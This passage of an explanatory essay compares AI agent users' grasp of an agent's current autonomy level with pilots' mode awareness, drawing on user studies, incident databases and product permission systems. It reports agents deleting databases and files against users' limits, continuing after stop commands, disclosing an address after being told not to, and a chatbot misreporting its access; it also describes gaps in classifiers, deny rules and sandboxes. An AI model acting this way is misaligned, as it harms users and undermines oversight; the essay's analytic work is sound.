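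A lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. Those commands were new, so they are unlikely to have been lost in the same way. The agent may not have received them until it had finished a series of actions, or it may have received them and carried on, in which case it was breaking a restriction she had just restored.

The deletion of the Replit database is harder to classify. Huang doesn't report that the agent had lost the investor's written limits from its memory. If the agent could still read them, the level hadn't changed and the agent violated it. If it had lost them before the deletion, the level had changed, as it did for Yue. Either way, the software allowed the deletion, so it wasn't enforcing the limits at that point.

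Huang's account of both incidents is second-hand, and it attributes the Replit story to Fortune. It is therefore reasonable evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of why. Determining why would require a record of the text each model received just before it started deleting. It is clearer that neither product enforced the user's restriction, so either forgetting or disobeying it was enough to cause the harm. Huang concludes that neither product treated the restriction as durable.

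Robb also tried to restrict his agent by telling it what not to do. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that after the failed sale he wrote to Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me", and Muse apologised. He also told it to stop giving out his address, then had some friends test whether it would obey. According to Politis, Muse gave the address to five more people. The instruction was recent, so it is less likely to have been lost. If his standing approval and the message template were still active, the automatic replies may have continued to include the address whatever he wrote in the chat, and his instruction would never have changed the agent's autonomy level.

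### Written and enforced restrictions

A restriction written in the conversation works by influencing the AI model that chooses the agent's actions. The model receives the conversation as text and usually follows instructions in it, but it may misread one or give more weight to something else. The model can also receive only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software may replace older messages with a summary (*compaction*). If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "don't delete anything", the model no longer has it.

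An enforced restriction works outside the model. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, separate software checks the tool call against a rule and blocks the call. The restriction holds even if the rule is no longer in the agent's context or the agent would not have followed it.

Many products have restrictions that fall between these two. The table shows several ways to tell an agent not to email anyone outside the company.

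| Form of the restriction | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the conversation | The agent's own model | Compaction removes it, or the agent misreads or disobeys it |
| The same sentence, in a product whose classifier also reads the conversation | The agent's model and a second model | Compaction removes it, or both models misjudge the action |
| A plain-English instruction in a settings file | A classifier | The classifier misjudges the action |
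| A rule that blocks a tool or command | Ordinary software | The agent finds another way to do it that the rule doesn't cover |
| An email account that can't send outside the company | The email service | An administrator gives the account more access |

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that reads the conversation and can block the agent's actions. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its code changes, the classifier blocks uploads even where its normal rules would allow them. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the restriction is lost if compaction removes the message containing it, which can happen. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, because it blocks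 the action in every permission mode.

The same classifier is stricter about approvals than about restrictions. To clear a block on a dangerous action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify which version of the code the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action, unless the user says it should continue to apply. A vague sentence can therefore stop the agent more easily than it can permit a dangerous action, which is safer. Muse's "Allow Always" had the opposite effect, because one click gave Muse lasting permission that Robb's later instructions apparently didn't revoke.

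Cursor stores plain-English instructions in a file, where compaction can't remove them, but the instructions only make its classifier more likely to block an action. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked. In June 2026 the company changed its documentation to describe allowlists and the classifier as "best-effort guardrails" that don't provide a hard security boundary, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

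Enforced restrictions have gaps too. A rule that blocks a command may recognise it only in a certain form, and Anthropic warns that in an optional setting called Code Mode, the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't match. Sandboxes are more reliable, but products often include a way to run commands outside them. When a restriction in Cursor's sandbox makes a command fail, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox if the classifier approves, so the outcome again depends on a model's judgement.

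Enforcement also requires a restriction that software can check. "Don't delete any email until I tell you to" is easy to enforce, because the software can withhold the delete function or require approval for each use. "Don't accept a bad offer" is much harder, because someone has to decide what counts as bad. Yue's instruction was easy to enforce. If her agent had been able to read her mailbox but not delete anything, her email would have stayed intact even if the agent forgot the instruction.

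## Whether users know what an agent may currently do

Robb expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer, and he learned otherwise only after a buyer had come to his building. Whether many agent users should expect similar surprises depends partly on how closely their situation resembles a pilot's. The argument that they should has three premises, adapted from Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise: agents act without a new instruction from the user, users' understanding of agents has gaps, and agents give weak feedback.

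If all three premises are true, agent users should experience automation surprises as pilots did. This is an argument from analogy, and it could fail even if they are, because agent users might have some protection that pilots lacked. Its conclusion also covers more than autonomy levels. A user may be surprised that the agent visited a particular website while knowing it was allowed to visit any site, so surprise doesn't always mean the user was wrong about the level.

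### Acting without a new instruction

Agents meet this condition by design. In the supplier session, one message leads to eleven steps, and usage data suggest that many people give few approvals along the way.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so routine approvals have probably become rarer since. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an earlier Anthropic report, describes users gradually giving the agent more independence as they gain experience. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of these users may only have been changing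 a setting that never suited them.

Users can also approve an action without directing it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, though this alone proves little because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

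The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result weakens the idea that frequent requests keep users informed. Users who approve prompts without reading them know that the agent asks before acting, but not what it is about to do.

People may look more carefully at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

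Users who let the agent run still intervene. According to The Greek Courier, new Claude Code users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Users far more often let the agent finish and then objected, doing so after about 46% of their prompts. Similarly, flight crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from what the aircraft did. But an interruption doesn't show what the user had expected. A user might stop an agent because it did something they thought needed approval, or because it was writing poor code, even though they understood its autonomy level.

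### Gaps in what users understand

People who are new to agents don't fully understand what agents can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people who had never used one. Each attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or preparing slides for a talk, with Operator or a similar agent called Manus. They generally succeeded and rated the agents highly, but they learned what the agents could do by trial and error, and their understanding remained incomplete.

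Some of their mistakes were about who would do what. Several participants thought they should direct the agent one step at a time, so their first message described only the first step, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Operator asked participants making slides to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". This is close to a mistake about the autonomy level, because the participant misjudged how much of the work the agent would do before involving them.

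Regular users may misunderstand an agent's permissions in subtler ways. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any command that starts Python or Node, which run other programs. Because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can, Anthropic considers such a rule essentially the same as approving every command. Many programmers will know this, but others may believe they have made a narrow exception for one tool when they have removed nearly all the checks.

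The effect of these rules also depends on the mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, which would otherwise let commands bypass its classifier. Those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The settings file doesn't change, so a user who checks it in auto mode to find out what the agent may do would get the wrong answer, much as a pilot could read the right number on a display and misunderstand what it controlled.

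### Feedback that users can't follow

Agents sometimes give no feedback when they fail. In Shome and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many did not notice when Operator failed. It generally froze without an error message. One participant blamed their own ignorance of the product, and others suspected the website or their computer's security settings.

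Manus, by contrast, gave users too much feedback. It logged every action, but the log moved too fast to follow and showed important milestones in the same format as everything else. Some participants ignored the log and waited for the result. Others wanted to follow it but couldn't tell what entries such as "clicking element" meant. Too much feedback can leave users as poorly informed as too little, because they can easily miss the one entry showing that the agent has opened an email account when hundreds of others are about web pages.

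Coding agents show the permission mode more clearly, as Claude Code does in its status bar. But like a cockpit label, the display doesn't help users much to predict what will happen next. A user who correctly reads "auto mode" at step 9 of the supplier session still can't be sure whether the classifier will let the agent send the email at step 10.

All three premises are true of at least some agents and some users. The premise that agents act without new instructions has the strongest support, because that is what agents are for. The evidence about understanding and feedback comes mainly from beginners using products from 2025, and OpenAI has since merged one of those products into another, so the details may be out of date.

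### Twenty students and one agent

More recently, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) directly examined how people react when an agent acts without asking, in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

The agent found a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students gave ratings on several scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for how well the agent did, how much the students trusted it, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how well they understood beforehand what it would do.

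| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Understood what it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.20 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.75 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.70 |

The students' wish for the agent to ask first was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task, and their trust was significantly lower than for every task except the schedule. All 20 commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they would have liked a preview.

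Pochampally and colleagues had expected the submission check to involve the highest stakes, because a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file. Yet trust was higher for this task than for the email (3.80 vs. 3.10), and the wish for approval was lower (2.40 vs. 4.65). They suggest that people probably want to approve an action because it can't be undone and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. Most of the result may be explained by the fact that the agent only identified the right file and never submitted it, so the students could check its answer before anything happened.

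The results do support giving different tasks different autonomy levels. In one sitting, the same student was content to let the agent search files freely but wanted to approve an email. The user in the supplier session wants the same arrangement.

However, the students had asked for the email to be sent, and sending it was part of the written assignment. One participant admitted telling the agent to send it "once written" but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call the sending unauthorised, which is true only if approving a task doesn't approve its final step. Users may well feel that it doesn't, even though the agent followed their instructions.

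The schedule task provides better evidence of surprise. OpenClaw showed the schedule in the chat and also saved it as a file, but did not mention the file. Eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. A terminal window next to the chat displayed the agent's file operations, so the students may have had the information in front of them, as pilots did with the mode labels.

The study has limits besides its size. All the students came from one university and did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so growing familiarity could account for some of the differences. They used a test email account and invented documents. Pochampally and colleagues expect that real accounts and less technical users would produce stronger reactions, which is plausible but untested. The students also used a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without showing them first. If the agent had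 previewed every message, they might not have complained about the email.

### Regret and surprise

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted without specific approval, even though the user understands what it did and thinks it did a decent job. They distinguish it from two older problems. In a trust violation, the automation gets something wrong. In an automation surprise, as they use the term, the user is confused about what the automation did or why.

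They separate these problems because the remedies differ. Better work by the agent would prevent trust violations, and clearer information about its actions would reduce surprises. Neither would satisfy a user who knew exactly what the agent did but wanted to make the final decision.

Woods and Sarter count anything unexpected that the automation does as an automation surprise. The unannounced schedule file fits this broader definition, although Pochampally and colleagues discuss it as delegation regret. The table applies the definition to three steps of the supplier session.

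| Step | Automation surprise if | Delegation regret if |
|---|---|---|
| 8: deletes an old copy of the price sheet | The user didn't expect the agent to delete anything | The user agrees that the copy was useless but wanted to decide |
| 10: sends the email to the sales team | The user believed the agent would ask first | The email was good but the user wanted to read it first |
| 11: answers an outside supplier | The user didn't expect the agent to write to anyone else | The answer was good but the user wanted to approve it |

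Step 10 shows the difference between surprise and regret most clearly. A user who has seen that the session is in auto mode, and knows the email may go out without a prompt, isn't surprised when it does but may regret not having stopped it. A user who thought "ask first" was in force would be surprised. That user might also feel regret, or might read the email, find nothing wrong and be glad to have saved a click.

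At step 8, delegation regret is possible only if the deletion did no harm. If the user needed the old copy, the agent did the work badly, and the complaint is about the damage. The deletion would also surprise the user, though they may have understood the autonomy level. They had agreed to let the agent work on files and report afterwards, but hadn't imagined that the work would include deleting one.

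The distinction is least useful at step 11. Delegation regret applies only if the agent did the work well, and it's hard to say what "well" means for work nobody requested. The reply might be accurate and polite even if the company had good reasons not to send it.

Only surprise about whether the agent would ask for permission can show that a user was wrong about its autonomy level. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, all 20 students reacted to the email by saying what the agent should have done, but the study didn't record what they had expected it to do. Their reaction, the study's most striking result, therefore isn't evidence of mistaken beliefs. The eight students who were surprised by the file had failed to predict an action, which is closer to a pilot's loss of mode awareness, but they may never have thought about whether OpenClaw needed permission to save files.

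### What incident records add

Incident records show that agents have often exceeded what users meant to delegate, both in experiments and outside them. Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases, covering 2016 to 2026, and sorted them into 12 types of failure, which can overlap. They also coded each incident as low autonomy, where a person took part in every contribution the agent made, or high autonomy, where the agent worked alone between contacts with a person. Three of the types concern what users know about the limits of an agent's authority.

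| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does more, or reaches further, than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Overextension of delegated authority: permission given for one purpose spreads to other activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 19 |

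Boundary violation was the largest of the 12 types, but it covers very different events. In one, an image generator lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph, which has little to do with autonomy levels. The category also combines cases where an agent did more than the user asked with cases where the user couldn't tell what the agent could access or do. Wang and colleagues merged these because in both the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. That is a sensible way to classify harm, but the total of 261 doesn't separate users who misunderstood the rules from users whose agent broke them.

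The 38 cases of limited visibility are closer to the cockpit problem. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

These counts cannot show how common such failures are. The databases contain events that became public, so they probably include too many severe cases and too few that companies dealt with privately. They also leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. The search also missed some relevant incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the collection.

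Harmless surprises are especially unlikely to appear in incident databases, because a student who finds an unexpected schedule file doesn't report it. Woods and Sarter noted that breakdowns between crews and automation usually had no significant consequences, and researchers learned about many of them by watching pilots in simulators. A list of agent incidents is therefore more like a list of aircraft accidents than like the simulator studies.

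No published study appears to have compared the autonomy level users believe an AI agent has with the level in force. Researchers could do this by pausing a session before a step, asking the user whether the agent will request approval, and comparing the answer with what the agent then does. Pochampally and colleagues came closest when they asked students how well they had understood what OpenClaw would do, but they didn't test that understanding. The students rated their understanding a fairly high 3.75 for the schedule task, although eight of them were surprised during it. The ratings did not differ significantly between tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but users' confidence in their understanding clearly can't replace a test of it.

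Without such a measurement, the case for expecting agent users to lose track of the level depends heavily on how far they resemble pilots.

### Training and practice

Most agent users receive no training, which makes it harder for them to track the agent's autonomy level. Pilots, by contrast, study their aircraft's automation and practise in simulators before they fly passengers. An airline would not introduce a change to its autopilots the way Anthropic changed Claude Code's default to auto mode. Users who had never chosen a default got a notice in the product, and some who had chosen one got a prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.

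The difference is smaller than it sounds, because pilots' training was also incomplete. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach the systems fully, so they taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Competition between airlines kept reducing training time. The crew's general expertise often protected passengers, because it let the crew recover after a surprise. Agent users may lack that expertise too. An office worker who is new to agents may not know that a file has been deleted, whereas an experienced programmer can restore it from a backup.

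Even users with a lot of practice may not always know what an agent is currently allowed to do. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey still reported surprises after all their time on the 737-300. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and at that rate a user would need less than a year to match the pilots' average time on the aircraft. The studies by Shome and by Pochampally and their colleagues don't show whether practice is enough with agents, since nearly everyone in them was a beginner.

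Mode errors also seem possible in products for the general public, not only in airliners. Ordinary drivers are a useful comparison because they use automation at several levels, usually without special training. One incident that Wang and colleagues describe is a fatal crash in which a Tesla had been driving on Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver was supposed to supervise, but his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it.

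This answers only part of the objection. It shows that someone without a pilot's training, using a consumer product, can stop doing the job that a level of automation requires, but it doesn't show that the driver mistook which level was engaged. He may have known he was supposed to watch the road and trusted the car anyway, in which case a clearer label would not have helped him.

### Open-ended work

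An agent product usually has far fewer modes than an aircraft's autoflight system, so their names are easier to remember, but it is harder to know what each mode permits. With enough effort, a pilot could learn the rules of every autoflight mode. Each flight mode controls a few quantities, such as speed and altitude, whereas a permission mode may apply to any action the agent can take with its tools.

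Two people using the same mode of the same product can also have agents with quite different freedoms, because their standing approvals and written instructions differ. Experience with one product may not help much with another either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews the permission systems that researchers have proposed and examines five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It finds that the approaches vary widely, including in whether and how the software enforces a user's restrictions. A restriction that the software enforces in one product may therefore be only a request to the agent in another.

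On balance, open-ended work makes it harder for users to keep track of what an agent may currently do. Its main advantage is that users can describe what they want in their own words instead of learning a fixed set of modes. But that helps only if the software applies the limits they describe.

### Absence

A pilot has to stay in the cockpit and monitor the flight, but an agent's user may start a session and leave, as Fowler did before Operator bought his eggs. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study said an agent's slowness mattered less if they could do something else while it worked. A user who isn't watching can't notice a change of autonomy level when it happens, so a mistaken belief about what the agent may do can last for the rest of the session.

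Staying to watch an agent also has drawbacks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey doesn't establish which caused the other. In 59% of the responses about what would make them give agents more autonomy, developers mentioned limits on what an agent can do or a way to see or undo what it does. One respondent wanted to set exact limits "without having to supervise every action".

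Even a user who watches an agent constantly may not be able to stop a failure in time. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. They found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a realistic chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved high autonomy.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent can usually stop. A crew that is confused about the mode must work it out while the aircraft keeps moving. If an agent pauses before sending an email and waits for the user to return, the user can take an hour to find out which rules apply. The user's absence is therefore much less dangerous when the agent waits for approval at the right moments. When it doesn't, the user's absence makes the autonomy level harder to track than the mode was for pilots.

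### Asking the agent

The pilots Woods and Sarter interviewed kept asking themselves the same questions about the automation, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?", and had to work out the answers from labels and settings. An agent's user can ask the agent and get a reply in plain language. This is the one difference that clearly could make it easier to track what the agent may do. At step 9, for example, the user can ask whether the agent will send the email without checking.

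The user has to think of asking, though. Someone who is confident that the agent will stop before it sends anything has no reason to check, even if they are mistaken. Some users also hesitate to interrupt. Manus accepts new messages while it is working, but participants in Shome and colleagues' study worried that a message would distract it or make it lose its progress.

An agent's answer about what it may do can also be wrong. An AI model's information about its permissions comes only from its instructions and the conversation, and may not match what the surrounding software allows. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. My AI is a chatbot, but an agent could make the same mistake about an email account, saying that it will ask before sending a message when a standing approval allows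 it to send immediately. A user who relied on that answer would be more confident but still wrong about the agent's current autonomy level.

Asking an agent what it can do may cause the action the user is worried about. In Lim and Neo's coding sessions, agents sometimes responded to a question by changing files. An agent may also take "Can you email the supplier?" as a request and send the email.

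## Keeping the current level visible and predictable

An agent can misreport its permissions, so users need to learn the autonomy level from the software that enforces it. That software can display the level, ask for approval when a new task begins, let permissions expire when a task ends, or have few enough levels that users can remember how they work. Aircraft designers have tried displays and simpler modes, with mixed results.

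### Displaying the level

A display helps only if the user looks at it, takes in what it shows and knows what that means for the next step. The mode labels in an airliner's cockpit should work well, because pilots are trained to check them and sit directly in front of them.

Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens tested this in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using an eye tracker to record where pilots looked. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They had to handle a runway change, new altitudes and a turn off the programmed route. Three times, the researchers also replaced a mode label with one that didn't suit the situation, without changing what the aircraft did.

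*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots looked at the mode labels only 2.5% of the time. Their glances at the labels lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other indications on the same display. They preferred to watch what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each false label, but only one pilot noticed that a label was wrong, and only once.

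The false labels were a rather unfair test, because the aircraft kept flying correctly and ignoring the labels did no harm. In another event, which did have consequences, the pilots entered a new cruising altitude and the automation changed to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the twenty pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other sixteen had looked at the label and done nothing, and many pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed at its cruising altitude. A brighter label might have helped the seven who never looked, but the nine who did look needed to know what it meant.

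Announcing each change also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. In an experiment by Björklund and colleagues, which Sarter also reviews, the mode changed 418 times over twelve simulated flights in a Boeing 737. Pilots looked at the new label within ten seconds after 47% of the changes, between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%, and never after the remaining 40%. Whether the pilots or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference.

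Pilots can watch the labels closely when they have a reason to. In a NASA study of ten crews flying difficult approaches, at least one pilot was looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight, and the pilot who wasn't flying glanced at them every 4.1 seconds on average. Many of these approaches included bad weather, equipment failures or unexpected instructions, so the crews probably expected trouble, unlike an office worker waiting for a price sheet.

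A small label such as "auto" in the corner of the screen is therefore unlikely to help agent users much. A label that describes behaviour, such as "Asks before sending email", should help more. *Automatic Detection of Interaction Vulnerabilities in an Executable Specification* (Feary, 2007) cites an earlier experiment in which experienced pilots became significantly better at predicting what the autopilot would do when its labels matched what it was doing. Pilots mostly watch the aircraft's behaviour, so it would also make sense to put the label next to the agent's work, where the user is already looking. Neither change would help a user who is away from the screen.

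### Asking when a new task begins

Users who are away will eventually see a request for approval, because the agent waits for them. At a task boundary, the agent would finish the price sheet, pause before opening the email account, and describe the email task. The user would then make one decision about a recognisable task instead of several about individual tool calls.

The evidence for asking rarely is stronger than the evidence for asking at task boundaries. Mumaw and Billman cite research showing that people who monitor something continuously can get worse at it within 15 minutes. Pilots' minds also wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, although some pilots seem able to prevent this when they expect a short, important period. Users may likewise pay more attention to a few requests they know are important. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands,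 and Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen 50 or more prompts. But Anthropic compared early prompts with late ones and did not compare prompts between tasks with prompts during a task.

*Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a prototype agent that adjusts how much it explains and how often it asks for approval. Testers disagreed about the most communicative setting. One found it visually tiring, while another liked its suggestions about what to ask next. A third disliked it "because I had to approve everything" but still wanted some oversight of the agent's plans before it carried them out, which is close to approval at task boundaries. That is one person's opinion, and the developers don't report how many people took part.

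The timing of requests also depends on software that can find the task boundaries. With boundary marks like Wei's, more than half of the requests would come when the agent had little new to ask about.

Even a well-timed request can fail if the user doesn't read it properly. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment in which people followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene. They compare this to the accident on Spanair flight 5022, in which a routine check before take-off missed an incorrect flap setting. A user checking an email for spelling mistakes could miss an outside address in the same way. At step 11 of the supplier session, the agent should therefore ask whether it may write to someone outside the company, not just whether it may send the message.

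An agent that asks for permission at the boundary also asks too early for the user to see the finished work, such as a drafted email. Most of the students who used OpenClaw wanted a preview, so the agent would have to ask again before sending, or wait to ask until it had a draft to show.

### Letting permissions expire

When permissions expire with the task, an approval for one task can't carry over to the next. The software records what the user approved, which task it was for and what counts as the end. For the email to the sales team, the permission could cover one message about the new prices and end when the agent sends it.

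A permission has to be narrow as well as temporary. Robb's "Allow Always" would have caused the same trouble if it had lasted for only one sale, because the agent gave out his address and accepted the low offer during that sale.

A related rule would let the agent lower its own autonomy level but never raise it, since unnecessary caution usually only causes delay. The software that enforces permissions would have to include this rule, along with a separate control that only the user can operate. An instruction to the agent wouldn't be enough, since a Cursor user reported that the mode changed even after the software had rejected the switch.

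Microsoft's customers set an autonomy level in advance for each of their repair agent's tasks. The prototype in *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* adjusts the level during the work. A second agent monitors how complex and risky the task seems and how comfortable the user is with it. If the user is a beginner, for example, or the work involves sensitive data, the system can add explanations and approval requests. The user may get a notice of this change and can override it, but when the user seems confident again or the task ends, the extra requests "quietly revert" to the previous setting.

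The rule allows the software to add requests, because that lowers the autonomy level. If the software removes them because the user seems confident, it raises the level based on a guess. Several testers didn't notice any of these adjustments until the developers pointed them out. The developers consider this a sign that a well-calibrated system can feel seamless, but in a cockpit it would count as a loss of mode awareness. It would be safer for the software to announce the extra requests when they begin and keep them until the user turns them off.

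Narrow permissions can leave work unfinished, because an agent often needs something that nobody foresaw. The prototype's developers report testers' opinions but not how many tasks the agent completed, so their results don't show how often this happens. Results from the permission model built by Wu and colleagues allow a very rough estimate. If a task needed ten permissions, and each had an independent 85.1% chance of being right, as in their results, the model would get all ten right in only about 20% of tasks. Far fewer tasks might fail than this suggests, because some mistakes would grant too much access rather than too little, and mistakes probably cluster in unusual tasks. Even so, a small error rate per permission can make errors likely over a whole task, and every wrong refusal leads to another request or unfinished work.

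### Fewer levels and simpler rules

Users can't predict changes of level if the rules are too complicated to learn. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant, describes an extreme case in Aviation Today. Researchers found that 289 rules governed changes between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and that the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

A single rule can cause trouble too if it doesn't fit what people are trying to do. On the MD-80, pilots sometimes adjusted the vertical speed to level off more smoothly. This switched the autopilot to vertical-speed mode, which had no target altitude, so the aircraft didn't level off. The rule made sense to engineers because the mode was meant to hold a constant rate of climb or descent. Pilots saw no reason why smoothing the climb should cancel the target altitude, and several aircraft flew past their assigned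 altitudes after the MD-80 entered service.

Boeing designed a system with seven modes for the whole flight, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. According to Rosenkrans, its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". The system also shows whether the aircraft is following the programmed route or a target the pilot has just entered. Aviation Week's *Modern Cockpit Complexity Challenges Pilot Interfaces* reports that many experts want fewer modes and no automatic changes between them.

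Riley led a team at Honeywell that tried to remove the modes. Pilots gave the aircraft commands worded like a controller's instructions, for example to cross a certain point above a certain altitude. Ten pilots planned and modified a route with both this system and a modern graphical one. They took about half as long with the command system, and one couldn't finish with the graphical one. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, Riley was evaluating his own team's design, and he reports how quickly pilots worked but not how many mode errors they made.

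Airliner cockpits have changed little despite these efforts, partly because manufacturers would have to certify a new design and airlines would have to retrain their pilots. Agent developers don't face these obstacles and can change a product in a week, though users then have to relearn the rules.

The drawback of having fewer levels is that each one has to cover more kinds of work. If an agent could only ask about everything or nothing, the user in the supplier session would have to choose between twelve requests and none. It is probably better to keep the three levels this user wants and simplify the rules for switching between them. Honeywell's approach would also suit agents, provided the software enforced the limits users described.

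### Checking a design before release

Designers can find some causes of mode confusion before anyone uses the product. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, proposed a method that uses three descriptions. The first covers every state of the machine and the events that move it between states. The second covers the same machine as its users understand it from the manual and the display. The third states what users must be able to predict. The designer runs the first two together and looks for points where the user could no longer make one of those predictions.

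*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes Degani's own experience of the problem. He had set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator to drive at 60. About ten miles later he took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing down, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again. He lost control as the car sped into a junction, which was luckily empty. The car had no indicator for the cruise control, and its switches looked the same whether or not it had a speed to return to, so knowing exactly how the system worked would not have helped a driver who had forgotten setting it.

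The same can happen with an agent. Suppose one has three modes: plan only, ask first and act freely. A button cycles through them in that order, and a label shows the mode the user last selected with it. In plan-only mode, the agent sometimes asks a question. The user's answer just adds a detail to the plan, unless the software has marked the plan as finished. In that case, the software treats the answer as approval and changes the mode to act freely, but the label still shows "plan only". Nothing on the screen shows whether the plan has been marked as finished.

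The user knows only that the button changes the mode and that the agent can't change files in plan-only mode. To stay in control, the user must be able to predict whether the agent's next file change will be blocked, wait for approval or happen immediately.

The combined model tracks the actual mode and the mode the user expects. If an event *e* takes the machine from state *q* to state *q′*, and the user perceives it as event *m(e)*, the combined model moves from *(q, p)* to *(q′, p′)*, where *p* and *p′* are the states the user expects before and after the event. If the user perceives nothing, *p* stays the same. In this example, answering a question about an unfinished plan and answering one about a finished plan are different events for the machine, but the user perceives both as "answer".

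| Before the event | Event | Actual mode afterwards | Expected mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plan only | User presses the button | Ask first | Ask first |
| Both plan only | User answers, plan unfinished | Plan only | Plan only |
| Both plan only | User answers, plan finished | Act freely | Plan only |
| Actual act freely, expected plan only | Agent edits a file | Act freely | None, because the user thinks this can't happen |
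| Actual act freely, expected plan only | User presses the button | Ask first | Ask first |

Three actual modes and three expected modes make nine combinations. Only four of them can occur, and in one of those the user expects the wrong mode. A designer could find this mismatch by hand in a few minutes, but a real product has too many combinations to check that way.

Degani and colleagues require a design to pass two tests. Anything the machine does that the user can perceive must also be possible in the user's model of the machine, and no event may have several outcomes that the user needs to tell apart but can't. The agent fails the second test when the user answers the question, because one kind of answer can lead to two modes. It fails the first when it edits a file while the user believes it is in plan-only mode. The tests can therefore reveal the fault as soon as the user answers, whereas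 the user would probably notice it only when the agent edits the file.

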